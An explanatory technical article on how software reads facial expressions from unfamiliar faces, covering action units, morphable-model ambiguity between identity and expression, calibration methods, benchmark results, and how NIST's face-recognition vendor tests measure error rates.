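# Reading expressions from unfamiliar faces, judged by face-recognition test standards

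## What an expression-reading system does, and why it must work on strangers

An expression-reading system is software that takes images of a face and outputs an expression, an emotion label or an emotion score. Engineers have built these systems since the late 1990s. Early ones needed manual set-up, but current ones run on a laptop with an ordinary camera, and several are free to download. Film and game studios use them to animate characters, psychologists use them to code video, and suppliers to the car industry sell them as a way to gauge the mood of people in the car.

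The closest relative of expression reading is face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition independently, by running developers' software on images the developers have never seen. How well that kind of test would suit expression reading depends on what each technology has to do with a face. It also depends on separating two questions that sellers tend to merge: whether the software measures the movement of the face correctly, and whether that movement reveals what the person feels.

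### One frame, from camera to emotion score

Suppose a dashboard camera films a driver smiling at a passenger's joke. A single frame of that video goes through five steps.

An expression-reading system first detects faces. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT whose detector outputs a rectangle around each face and a confidence score for it.

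The next step is markerless tracking, which follows the movements of a face in ordinary images, with no dots or sensors on the skin. The software places points called landmarks on features such as the corners of the lips and the edges of the eyelids. In OpenFace 3.0, a neural network produces a heatmap for each landmark, which gives the probability that the point lies at each position in the image. The software then averages the positions, weighted by probability, to get the landmark's coordinates. On a standard set of photographs with 68 hand-marked points per face, Hu and colleagues measured an average error of 2.87% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. That is roughly two and a half millimetres on an adult face, and a faint smile may move the lip corners no further. The software also uses the landmarks to rotate, scale and crop the picture, so that every later step receives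 an upright face of the same size.

The third output is measured movement. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026), a toolkit, provides it in two forms. One is a set of 52 "blendshapes", numbers that each give the strength of one predefined deformation, such as an open jaw, and that an animator can transfer to a digital character. The other is a set of action units, the elementary facial movements explained below. The toolkit marks 18 of them as present or absent and grades 14 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both forms require the software to separate a face's underlying shape from its movement, which is a separate mathematical problem. For the driver, the output might be raised lip corners at strength 3, raised cheeks at 2 and still brows.

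The system then labels the driver's expression "happiness". Both toolkits choose one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust or contempt. OpenFace 3.0 takes 38 milliseconds per frame on a computer without a graphics card, or about 26 frames a second.

The last step is affect inference, which goes from a measured expression to a claim about what the person feels. Wu and colleagues' toolkit scores how pleasant and how agitated a person's state is, classifies four-second clips as pain or no pain, and estimates depression on the 0 to 63 scale of a standard questionnaire from as little as half a minute of talk. It also estimates the personality that an observer would attribute to someone after fifteen seconds of video. The toolkit includes a model for the person's actual personality too, but Wu and colleagues reserve it for research because it does not yet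 perform well enough for real use.

Software need not compute these five steps in the order given here. In OpenFace 3.0, one shared description of the face feeds three separate modules, for action units, gaze and emotion. The emotion module never receives the action units, so it can output "happiness" for the driver while the action-unit module misses the raised cheeks. In OpenAHBU, a later step can change an earlier one. When a user switches on several functions, an add-on module refines the output of one with the output of another, and the expression label can adjust the action units. The add-on increases the number of parameters by less than 2%, and Wu and colleagues report consistent gains from it. However, an action unit from this toolkit may already contain some of the emotion reading, so a tester checking whether the software measures movement correctly would have to know which functions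 were running.

### Action units, emotion words and two scales

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978 and revised it in 2002. It breaks visible facial movement into action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU1 raises the inner end of the eyebrow, AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheek and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, counts roughly thirty such units in *Action units* and likens them to an alphabet, because almost any facial configuration is some combination of them. For example, a smile that involves only the mouth is AU12, and one that also involves the eyes is AU6 plus AU12.

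Human coders do this work by eye, in slow motion. In *FACS Background*, Rosenberg, who trains coders, puts the average at 100 minutes of work for one minute of behaviour. The Paul Ekman Group, in *Facial Action Coding System*, estimates that learning the manual takes 50 to 100 hours. The time required explains much of the demand for software. Coders record which units moved without judging emotion, so their codes contain information that an emotion label lacks. Rosenberg prefers "facial events" to "expressions", because "expressions" implies that something inside has come out, and thinks that most facial behaviour probably expresses no internal state. Ekman and Friesen also wrote EMFACS, a shortcut in which coders score only the combinations likely to matter for emotion, but it still produces AU codes that somebody must interpret.

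Emotion categories are the second vocabulary. Ekman's list of basic emotions has six members (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), to which datasets usually add "neutral" and often "contempt". Both toolkits train on *AffectNet*, a collection of about a million face photographs from the web. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), who introduced it, point out that mixed emotions do not fit a short list of words and that a word does not show intensity. It is also unclear whether the words refer to feelings or to looks. Hu and colleagues call their eight outputs emotions, while Wu and colleagues use the same eight words but class them as observable behaviour, along with landmarks and action units. If "happiness" refers only to a look, a system can correctly apply it to someone who is miserable. Psychologists dispute how often look and feeling match, so a buyer needs to know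 which of the two a vendor means.

The third vocabulary replaces words with two scales, usually running from −1 to 1. Valence is how positive or negative a state is, and arousal is how excited or calm it is. In the example from *Fine-Grained Facial Expression Analysis Using Dimensional Emotion Model* (2018), anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. The scales can capture small changes that a category would miss. The scores are less like measurements than they appear, since for AffectNet a paid or trained observer chose them by looking at a photograph of a stranger.

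Researchers now often ask one model for all three vocabularies at once. The competition track that *AffectFuse* (2026) addresses uses about 221,000 video frames and requires valence and arousal, one of eight expressions, and twelve action units. Its eighth expression is "other", where AffectNet has contempt, so even "eight expressions" is not a fixed list. The organisers rank entries by a sum:

score = (mean agreement on valence and arousal) + (mean F1 over the eight expressions) + (mean F1 over the twelve action units)

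F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. Adding the three parts makes it easy to rank teams, but a team can move up the ranking by predicting observers' mood ratings better without measuring movement any better. The total therefore cannot be used to answer either of the two questions separately.

### People whom nobody can record in advance

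Reading expressions is easier with a film or game actor, because the studio can record the actor's face beforehand. In *MetaHuman Animator Identity Take Guidelines in Unreal Engine*, Epic Games tells studios to film each performer in a set of poses before animating a face from depth data. A neutral pose is essential, with the face relaxed, lips closed, teeth touching and eyes forward. Epic strongly recommends a second pose that shows the teeth, and iPhone footage also needs left and right views. The studio should film the set again if the performer's make-up or facial volume changes much, or if it switches to another device. In *Create a MetaHuman Identity in Unreal Engine*, Epic Games says the software does not enforce a match between the recorded identity and the performer, but advises one.

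This is per-person calibration. It produces a neutral reference, the shape of a person's face at rest, and the software measures expression as a departure from that shape. Epic ties the identity requirement to depth data. *MetaHuman Animation from Mono Video Capture in Unreal Engine* describes another Epic tool, which captures face and body from a single ordinary camera such as a webcam. Epic marks it as experimental and not ready for production. Even so, an actor whose capture goes wrong can do another take, and an animator can correct the result by hand.

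Smart Eye (2025), a Swedish supplier to carmakers, lists facial expression analysis among the functions of its cabin cameras, to help the car "understand the mood and behaviors of the people in the car". The analysis is based on emotion recognition software from its subsidiary Affectiva. Smart Eye says its driver monitoring systems are in 372 car models and more than three million cars on the road, but those figures do not show how many cars have expression analysis. A carmaker could perhaps record an owner's neutral face once, much as the car stores a seat position, but it could hardly do so for every passenger or everyone who borrows the car.

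Calibration doesn't suit other uses any better. A job applicant may appear on camera for only one interview, and an applicant who knows what the neutral recording is for has a reason to pose it. Hu and colleagues mention robots that teach students and adapt to their facial cues, but a school would have to record every pupil and do so again as the children grew. (European law now restricts emotion inference at work and in education, whatever its accuracy.) Someone who opens a chatbot with the camera on expects to start talking at once. In all these cases, the software must read the expression of a face it has not seen before.

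Reading a stranger's expression from one frame is hard because the software has no earlier image to compare it with. FACS coders describe changes, such as a brow coming down or a new crease appearing. In a single frame, a person whose brows sit low at rest looks rather like another person using AU4, and a mouth that naturally turns up at the corners looks like a weak AU12. The software has to guess both the resting face and the movement from a picture that shows only the two combined.

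### How face recognition treats the same photograph

Face recognition also starts by finding the face and aligning it. A neural network then turns the picture into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, called an embedding or template. No single number stands for the nose or the chin. Developers train the network on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two photographs, the software usually treats their lists as vectors and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C = (0, 0.6, 0.8) each have length 1. A and B score 0.96, while A and C score 0.48. If the operator has set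 the threshold for accepting a match at 0.7, the software treats A and B as the same person and A and C as different people. The software can be used at a border because it works on people who were not in its training photographs.

The two technologies should therefore respond to faces in opposite ways. Let f(p, e) be the numbers that a network produces from a photograph of person p with expression e. A recognition system should give nearly the same f for one person smiling and frowning, and a clearly different f for two people with the same smile. An expression-reading system should give nearly the same f for two people with the same smile, and a different f when either of them frowns.

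In practice the two share some parts. OpenFace 3.0 gets its general facial features from a network that began as a face-recognition network. Hu and colleagues first trained only the new expression, gaze and action-unit modules on top of it, for five passes through the data, and then retrained nearly the whole system for another fifteen. The resulting system matched AffectNet's label for 60% of test photographs, with eight labels to choose from. That suggests the recognition network had kept some information about expression, though the system could also have relearned it during retraining.

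The opposite leak, of identity into expression, does more harm to an expression reader. The IEEE lists identity, along with head pose and lighting, among the factors that change how an action unit looks and make it harder to detect. If traces of identity remain in the numbers, a heavy brow can raise a person's anger score in every frame of a video, however that person feels. A developer may never notice this error if the same people appear in the training and test data, because the software has already learned how each of them looks at rest.

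## How a tracker separates the shape of a face from its movement

Most 3D face trackers use a morphable model, a statistical description of how face shapes vary, to try to separate the resting face from its movement. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter introduced these models in 1999 for faces at rest, and later researchers added a second part for expression.

### The standard model

A morphable model represents a face as a mesh of points joined into a surface. Every face uses the same points in the same order, so a point that marks the left corner of the lips on one person marks it on everyone. The model builds each face by addition:

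observed shape = average face + (identity basis × identity coefficients) + (expression basis × expression coefficients)

Egger, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models*, write this as f = μ + M_id α_id + M_exp α_exp. The observed shape f is a list of the 3D coordinates of every point on the face, and μ is the same list for the average resting face. Each column of the identity basis M_id describes one way resting faces differ, by giving the direction and distance that every point moves. Engineers derive these columns from scans of many people at rest. The identity coefficients α_id are the amounts of each column needed to turn the average face into a particular person's resting face. The expression basis M_exp and its coefficients α_exp do the same for movement. For example, one column might move the lip corners outwards and up, and its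 coefficient sets how far.

The average face and the identity term together make up the neutral reference. A person's identity coefficients should stay the same from frame to frame, while the expression coefficients change. *RealDenseFace* (Li, Shao and Zhou, 2026) describes a tracker that estimates 300 identity coefficients per person and 118 other numbers per frame: 100 for expression, 12 for joints such as the jaw, and six for the position and direction of the head. The tracker uses FLAME, a publicly available morphable model that most of the recent systems in this section also use.

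Adding expression to identity is a simplification, because it moves the lip corners the same distance on every face for a given smile. The survey *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019) also covers multiplicative models, in which identity and expression interact, and nonlinear ones. It notes that the columns of an expression basis can overlap, carrying partly the same information. Overlap between the expression and identity columns causes more trouble for a system that has to read strangers' expressions.

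### Why one image cannot settle both sets of coefficients

Take the width of the mouth alone, with round numbers invented for illustration. The average resting mouth is 50 mm wide, and a full smile adds 8 mm. Let d be the difference between a person's resting mouth and the average, in millimetres, and let s be the strength of the smile, from 0 to 1. Then:

width = 50 + d + 8s

Suppose a tracker models mouth width in millimetres as 50 + d + 8s, where d is the person's difference from the average resting width and s is the strength of the smile, with 1 being a full smile. A woman whose resting mouth is 54 mm wide looks at the camera without smiling, so d is 4 and s is 0. A tracker that uses the average face sets d to 0, solves 54 = 50 + 8s and gets s = 0.5, a half smile. Any other pair for which d + 8s = 4, such as d = 2 and s = 0.25, fits the measurement equally well, so the width alone can't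 determine which pair is correct.

The tracker overstates her smile by the same amount, d/8, throughout the video. Her half smile is 58 mm wide, and the tracker scores it as a full smile. If a man's resting mouth is 46 mm wide, his half smile measures 50 mm and the tracker scores it as no smile at all. The tracker still measures changes within one person correctly, as long as the software does not cut off scores below 0 or above 1. It can therefore time the start of a smile well and still be wrong about whether the person is smiling.

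A real tracker can use more than the width of the mouth. A smile usually lifts the cheeks and deepens the folds beside the nose, while a wide mouth at rest does neither. The full model has thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred coefficients. Egger and colleagues point out that if no column of the model's matrix is a combination of the others, an exact 3D shape that the model can represent matches only one set of coefficients.

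Real faces never fit the model perfectly, though, and every measurement contains some noise. The effect of the noise depends on the angles between the identity patterns and the expression patterns. At 90 degrees, no movement resembles a difference between people. At 0 degrees, some movement is identical to one. Egger and colleagues prove that the volume of coefficient combinations compatible with a slightly noisy shape is proportional to

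(1 / sin θ₁) × (1 / sin θ₂) × … × (1 / sin θ_k)

where θ₁ to θ_k are the k angles between the two sets of patterns. A single angle of 10 degrees makes the volume almost six times larger than a right angle would. Ten angles of 30 degrees make it 1,024 times larger.

They then measured the angles in three models: FLAME, the Basel Face Model, and a model other researchers had trained on ordinary images and videos. In all three, even the strongest identity and expression patterns were not at right angles, and the smallest angle shrank quickly as they included more patterns. They also generated random faces with both an identity and an expression, then rebuilt each face using only one set of coefficients. The identity coefficients alone reproduced the expressions well. The expression coefficients alone were more limited, but they still recovered features that probably come from bone structure.

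A model's statistics rate extreme coefficients as improbable, but this doesn't always separate identity from expression. For some real photographs, Egger and colleagues found that the identity-only and expression-only versions were nearly as probable as the version that used both. Switching off half the model is an extreme test, and they expect a subtler effect in ordinary use. They also note that the statistics have been good enough for recognising faces across expressions. But face recognition only has to discard the expression, so a small error in the separation does little harm there, whereas an expression-reading system reports that error as part of the expression.

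Part of the difficulty comes from the scans engineers use to build the models. In 2008, researchers who added expressions to a morphable model noticed some smiles in the identity part, because few people can hold a perfectly neutral face for a scanner. Egger and colleagues write that "there is no real neutral facial expression". If so, the zero point of an expression score is partly a convention, even for a person the software has plenty of data on.

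### Recording the resting face first

Per-person calibration measures the unknown d. Weise, Bouaziz and colleagues (2011) used it in *Realtime performance-based facial animation* to let a person control a digital character through a Kinect, a games sensor that captures colour and depth. Bouaziz (2015) describes the preparation in *Realtime Face Tracking and Animation*. Each user held 15 prescribed expressions while turning their head slightly, so that the software could combine several noisy depth images of each one. Someone then marked lip and eye features by hand, which took about two minutes per expression, or half an hour in total. After less than ten minutes of computing, the system had 39 blendshapes fitted to that person and could track at 20 frames a second.

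With such a recording, the software can measure the woman's mouth at rest, 54 mm wide, and give her still face a score of zero. It can also be calibrated to her own full smile, which might add 6 mm instead of 8. But the scores depend on the recording being accurate. If she smiled faintly during it and her mouth measured 56 mm, the software would score every later smile 0.25 too low, and her full smile would read as 0.75. *Online Modeling For Realtime Facial Animation*, by Bouaziz, Wang and Pauly, reports that users have trouble taking up and holding a prescribed pose, such as a mouth open at a set angle, and often need several tries.

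Even a good recording leaves some ambiguity. The 39 blendshapes were not fully independent, and Bouaziz warns that several combinations can fit the same expression when the data are noisy. The face also filled only about 160 by 160 pixels of the sensor's image, so the system missed very subtle movements.

Developers still use recorded neutral faces when the person is willing. *3DRealHead* (2026) describes a system that builds a digital double of someone's head from one to three photographs with a neutral expression. The system represents expression as the difference in point positions between the neutral frame and the current one.

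### Learning the resting face while tracking

In 2013 Bouaziz, Wang and Pauly removed the need for a recording session. Their software starts with a rough model of the user's face and improves it during use by alternating between two steps. It first holds the face model fixed and solves for the head's position and the strength of each blendshape. It then holds the strengths fixed and adjusts the face model, taking earlier frames into account. A penalty favours solutions with few active blendshapes, because otherwise the software may represent one expression as a combination of several that partly cancel out. Once the camera has seen each blendshape often enough, the face model stabilises.

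Bouaziz and colleagues say the method needs no user-specific calibration, but the user has to enter the camera's view with a neutral face, so the first frame is in effect a very short calibration. An animator at a desk can start with a neutral face, but a passenger who gets into a car laughing will give the software a false starting point, which the later steps have to correct.

The method also used a depth sensor. By 2014, tracking without calibration worked at 28 frames a second with one ordinary video camera. The software was trained on public photographs to locate facial points, and it updated its estimate of the shape of the user's face as the camera recorded more expressions.

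More frames help mainly by showing a wider range of expressions. In the mouth example, each new frame adds one measurement and one unknown, the smile strength s in that frame, so there is always one more unknown than there are measurements. But s must lie between 0 and 1, so the narrowest mouth width in the video minus 50 is an upper limit on d, and the widest minus 58 is a lower limit. If the woman's mouth ranges from 54 to 62 mm, both limits equal 4, so d must be 4. If a short clip shows only 54 to 56 mm, d could be anything from −2 to 4. The clip would fit a woman with a 54 mm resting mouth who hardly moved it, but it would fit a woman with a 48 mm resting mouth who grinned throughout just as well.

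Li, Shao and Zhou's tracker keeps a small store of past frames and uses them to refine the identity coefficients as the video plays. During live tracking, it chooses frames that vary in head rotation, because a turned head shows the depth of the nose and chin, which a frontal view hides. These frames may all show the same expression, however, for example if the person frowns while looking around. The offline version has the whole video available and chooses frames that vary in expression as well.

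Li and colleagues tested both versions on five videos with a lot of head movement and measured the error in the estimated resting face against a 3D scan. The error was 1.73 for the live version, 1.69 for the offline version, and 1.85 for an average of the single-frame estimates from MICA, a network that predicts only a person's resting shape. The live version's error fell as it collected frames. It ran at 84 frames a second on a powerful graphics card, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Five videos are too few to estimate how large the gain is for people in general.

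### Estimating the resting face from one photograph

When there is only one image, or the system needs a result from the first frame, networks such as DECA (2021), EMOCA (2022) and SMIRK (2024) can estimate FLAME's identity and expression coefficients from one picture in a single pass. Their developers train them mostly on ordinary photographs, without 3D scans. During training, the software draws a face from the estimated coefficients, compares it with the photograph and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. EMOCA is also trained to preserve the picture's emotional content, and SMIRK uses a neural network to draw more realistic faces. But a 54 mm mouth looks much the same in a drawing whether the coefficients describe a wide mouth or a narrower one half smiling, so the comparison only weakly corrects a wrong split between identity and expression.

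Other systems fit the model to each photograph separately. In FlowFace, Pixel3DMM and RealDenseFace, a network first predicts where the points of the mesh lie in the picture, and the software then searches for the coefficients that best match its predictions. Pixel3DMM takes about 30 seconds per image, and RealDenseFace takes less than a fifth of a second.

In *Pixel3DMM*, Giebenhain, Kirschstein and colleagues (2025) built a test that directly measures how well such systems handle the neutral-reference problem. They chose 21 people and 20 varied expressions for each, and made 3D scans from several cameras. From each expressive photograph, a system has to reconstruct both the face as it appears there and the same person's resting face. They kept all 21 people out of their own training data. The results below, which Li and colleagues report for 391 scans, are the average distances from the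 scan to the nearest part of the reconstructed surface.

| System | Method | Resting face (mm) | Face as photographed (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECA | single pass | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| EMOCA | single pass | 1.49 | 1.78 |
| SMIRK | single pass | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| SHeaP | single pass | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| MICA | single pass, resting face only | 1.14 | – |
| FlowFace | fitting | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Pixel3DMM | fitting | 1.12 | 1.12 |
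| RealDenseFace | fitting | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The error for the face as photographed fell by a third between DECA and RealDenseFace, but the error for the resting face has fallen much less. For the resting face, MICA, a 2022 method built on a face-recognition network, is still within 3% of the best result, probably because such networks learn to ignore expression.

All three fitting systems start from MICA's estimate. FlowFace's final resting face is less accurate than that estimate, which suggests that its fitting moves some of the expression into the identity coefficients. When Giebenhain and colleagues removed MICA from Pixel3DMM, the error rose by only 5% for the face as photographed but by 15% for the resting face. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 other people and found increases of 3% and 12%. So a system can match the picture almost as well while dividing it wrongly between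 identity and expression, as Egger and colleagues' analysis predicts. Giebenhain and colleagues conclude that fitting methods can't separate identity and expression perfectly and need prior knowledge made for the purpose.

A distance of 1.1 mm is hard to compare with a smile of 8 mm because the test averages over the whole face, including the forehead and nose, which smiles barely touch. The test also measures the distance to the nearest part of the surface. If the software places the lip corner 4 mm too far out along the cheek, the real lip corner still lies close to the reconstructed surface, so the measured error is tiny. In the example, 4 mm is the difference between no smile and a half smile. Judging by eye, Giebenhain and colleagues found that DECA tended to understate expressions and EMOCA to exaggerate them, so the two could give quite different scores for the same faint smile.

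The test also included few people, all filmed in a studio. An older test, NoW, covers more people and more varied lighting, but it scores only the resting face, and most of its photographs show neutral or smiling people. TokenFace has the best NoW result in Li and colleagues' comparison but one of the largest errors on Giebenhain and colleagues' expressive photographs, at 1.78 mm. A tracker that recovers a resting face well from a nearly resting photograph may therefore still do poorly on a frown or a shout.

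More cameras would remove some of the uncertainty. *VGGTFace* (2025) reports better mouth shapes from several views than from single-view methods, including Pixel3DMM. But several views of one moment reveal only the face's 3D shape at that moment, and the ambiguity between identity and expression that Egger and colleagues describe remains even when that shape is known.

### Subtracting a person's typical values

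The simplest remedy needs no 3D model. If most frames of a video show a face at rest, a person's typical values are a fair estimate of their neutral reference. In *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection* (2015), Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson described each frame by 1,606 numbers covering the positions of facial points and the texture of the skin. They took the median of each number over a person's video and subtracted it from every frame. The software can update the medians as new frames arrive, so the method also works live.

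They trained detectors with and without the subtraction on three video collections, SEMAINE, DISFA and BP4D, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. With the subtraction, the average F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.46 across 14 combinations of action unit and collection. This overstates the overall benefit, because they listed only the combinations where the subtraction clearly helped. For the others, the effect was smaller or negative.

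The gains were uneven. For AU2, which raises the outer end of the eyebrow, F1 in SEMAINE rose from 0.34 to 0.59. For AU17, which pushes up the chin, it rose from 0.15 to 0.44. For AU12, the smile, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. Baltrušaitis and colleagues conclude that software needs the neutral face to recognise raised or lowered brows, a wrinkled nose, lowered or stretched lip corners and a raised chin, but can recognise raised cheeks and smiles quite reliably without it. The mouth example therefore overstates how much calibration helps with a real smile, which leaves other traces. It is harder to tell a naturally low brow from one that has been lowered.

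One detector trained on all three collections together, for the three action units they share, had an average F1 of 0.49 with or without subtracting the median face. The researchers suspect the reason is BP4D, where people spend less of the video at rest. The median face there is already an expression, so subtracting it introduces an error.

The same failure occurs when someone frowns through most of a short clip. Suppose a man's brows sit 20 mm above his eyes at rest and 16 mm above them when he frowns, and he frowns for 200 of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip. The median is 16 mm, so the software scores his frown as zero and the 100 relaxed frames as raised eyebrows. With a single photograph, the median is that photograph's own measurement, so every score is zero. An hour of driving footage would probably correct the median, but a ten-second clip is too short. Early versions of OpenFace,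 the toolkit that Baltrušaitis went on to develop, therefore offered separate models for single images and for video.

Lasting states are harder to separate from the shape of a face, because more video doesn't help. If a depressed person's lip corners hang slightly for weeks, the median shifts down with them, and the software measures movement from that lower position. This hardly matters to an animator. But in a system that claims to estimate depression, subtracting the median may remove the sign it is meant to detect, and leaving it in may mean scoring people on the natural shape of their mouths.

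*Norface* (2024) uses a different kind of normalisation that does not need a video of the person. It converts every face to one common identity, with the same pose and background, and then detects action units or expressions in the converted picture, so the detector does not have to handle differences between people. However, the conversion must separate expression from the shape of the original face, and a naturally low brow can still appear as a frown.

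How well a system can model a person's face depends on how much video it has received and what the person did in it. To compare two systems fairly on strangers, researchers need to give both the same amount of footage per person and report whether it included a resting face. Otherwise, a detector that had ten minutes of video to learn someone's brows may look better than one that had a single frame, even if the second would be the better choice for a job interview or the first seconds of a drive.

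## How face-recognition vendor tests are run

In NIST's vendor tests of face recognition, developers submit their software and NIST runs every submission on the same images. The tests are free, regular and open to developers anywhere in the world, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of workshop slides. Patrick Grother is a NIST scientist and co-author of the agency's test reports.

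### From software to error rates

A developer signs a participation agreement and sends NIST a compiled library, a file of machine code that other programs can run but that people can't easily read. NIST specifies the commands the library must accept, such as one to compare two photographs. It treats the software as a black box, so the report by NIST (2018) gives error rates for 127 algorithms without describing how any of them work. This protects trade secrets, which probably makes companies more willing to take part. Developers can submit a new version every few months, and Neurotechnology, a participating company, gives the limit as once every three months for the test that compares pairs of photographs.

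NIST then runs the library on sequestered data, meaning test images that developers never receive. Most are photographs taken by government agencies, such as mugshots, visa photos and border-crossing photos. The 2019 test of database searches used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). Visa photos are easier to recognize than border photos because staff take them from the front with a dedicated camera, in good light, and the subjects wear no glasses. Border photos vary more in head pose, cropping and exposure. One collection in the 2018 tests came from the internet, and NIST concedes that it was not truly sequestered, although developers did not know its composition.

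The software turns each photograph into a template and gives each pair of templates a similarity score, like the cosine described earlier. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so it can separate the scores of same-person pairs from those of different-person pairs. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the two people in a different-person pair should have the same sex, age and ethnicity. Random pairs would make the test too easy, because software could reject many of them by differences in sex or age alone.

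The two error rates are simple counts. For a threshold T, the score at which the software says yes:

FMR(T) = (different-person pairs that score T or more) / (all different-person pairs)

FNMR(T) = (same-person pairs that score below T) / (all same-person pairs)

A false match lets a stranger through on someone else's passport, and a false non-match turns away the passport's owner.

NIST first fixes the FMR, for example at one in a million. It then finds the threshold T that this share of different-person pairs reach, and measures the FNMR as the share of same-person pairs that score below T. It has to set T separately for each system, because one developer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. Even scores that look alike can mean different things. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 NEC algorithm scored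 the pair 0.562, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. About one in 500 different-person pairs score that high with the NEC algorithm, but fewer than one in two million do with the Paravision algorithm, so the lower score was much stronger evidence that both photographs showed Lennon.

### The trade-off between the two errors

Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. The table shows this for an invented system, tested on a million different-person pairs and a thousand same-person pairs.

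| Threshold T | Different-person pairs at or above T | FMR | Same-person pairs below T | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

An error trade-off curve plots FNMR against FMR at every possible threshold. NIST usually draws the FMR on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, because the rates that matter in practice are so small. A better system has a lower curve, but two curves can cross, so one system can do better than another at an FMR of one in a thousand and worse at one in a million. An FNMR therefore means little without the FMR at which it was measured. For example, the invented system misses 0.2% or 2% of genuine pairs, depending on which row is quoted.

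The system's operator chooses the operating point on the curve. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. NIST's one-to-one test uses the same rate by default.

### Measuring very rare errors

Ten thousand comparisons are too few to measure an error rate of one in a million, because the expected number of errors would be 0.01. Face-recognition tests can make enough comparisons by pairing every photograph with every other. One photograph each of n people gives n(n − 1)/2 different-person pairs, so 50,000 people give about 1.25 billion. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software would make about 1,250 false matches, and chance alone would shift that count by only about 3%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since each photograph appears in many pairs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance,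 Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that NIST's tests of demographic differences used over a billion different-person pairs and over a million same-person pairs.

Getting the right answers also takes almost no extra work, because once NIST knows who is in each photograph, it knows whether any two show the same person. Pairing photographs doesn't help with expression reading, because putting two smiles together gives no new answer about either one, so someone has to code each face. At Rosenberg's average speed for hand coding, a thousand hours of expert work would cover ten hours of video, and most frames would look nearly the same as the ones before them. A recognition test can therefore measure much lower error rates than an expression test can.

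### People the developers have never seen

NIST's test measures how well face-recognition software works on strangers. The software usually gets one reference photo of each person, then must accept a second photo of that person and reject photos of others. The developer cannot adjust the software to the people in the test or remove difficult photos. The Federation of American Scientists considers it especially unlikely that a developer has fitted its software to NIST's images, because the collection is large and not public.

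The separation could still be incomplete in two ways. Developers train on photographs from the web, sometimes many millions of them, and some people in NIST's files may also be in those collections. NIST can't check this, because it sees only the finished software. Developers also learn their scores after each submission, so they can keep the changes that helped and drop the others. With a few submissions a year, this should reveal only a little about the test images.

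The reference photo's partial counterpart in expression reading is a photo of the same person with a neutral expression. Every recognition system in the test gets a reference photo because it can't work without one. An expression-reading system can work with or without a neutral photo, so a tester who copied NIST's design would ideally report results for both.

### Searching a gallery

In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs, such as a passport photo and a live picture of the person holding the passport. In one-to-many identification, it compares one photograph, the probe, with a database called the gallery. NIST measures identification errors with two rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns anyone at or above the score threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is how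 often a search for someone who is in the gallery fails to return that person at or above the threshold.

Searching is harder because the software has a chance to make a false match with every person in the gallery. If it makes N independent comparisons, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is roughly N × FMR when the result is small.

In a simplified example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR between two women is one in 100,000, and the software never matches a woman to a man, so N is 20,000 for a search with a photograph of a woman. The approximation gives an FPIR of 0.20 for such searches and the exact formula gives 0.18. Even at this low FMR, nearly a fifth of searches for women who are not in the gallery return at least one false match. To keep the FPIR at 0.3% with 12 million entries, the software would need an FMR of about one in four billion.

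Some search software doesn't follow this formula. It may adjust its scores to the gallery or use an index to skip most comparisons, and its false alarms may hardly increase as the gallery grows. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* therefore calls for separate one-to-many tests, even for search systems built on one-to-one software.

Operators use search in two ways. When passengers board an aircraft, the system applies a high threshold and acts on the result with little human help. In a police investigation, it often applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% however accurate the software is.

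### From the 1990s tests to the results of 2026

The US government ran the first evaluation, FERET, from 1994 to 1996. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed in 2000 and ran again every few years. At a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, the best software wrongly rejected 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993 and 1% in 2006. Sharper photographs accounted for part of the improvement. In February 2017, NIST began a continuously open one-to-one test. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification* reports that by March 2023 the test had results for more than 700 submissions from over 250 providers.

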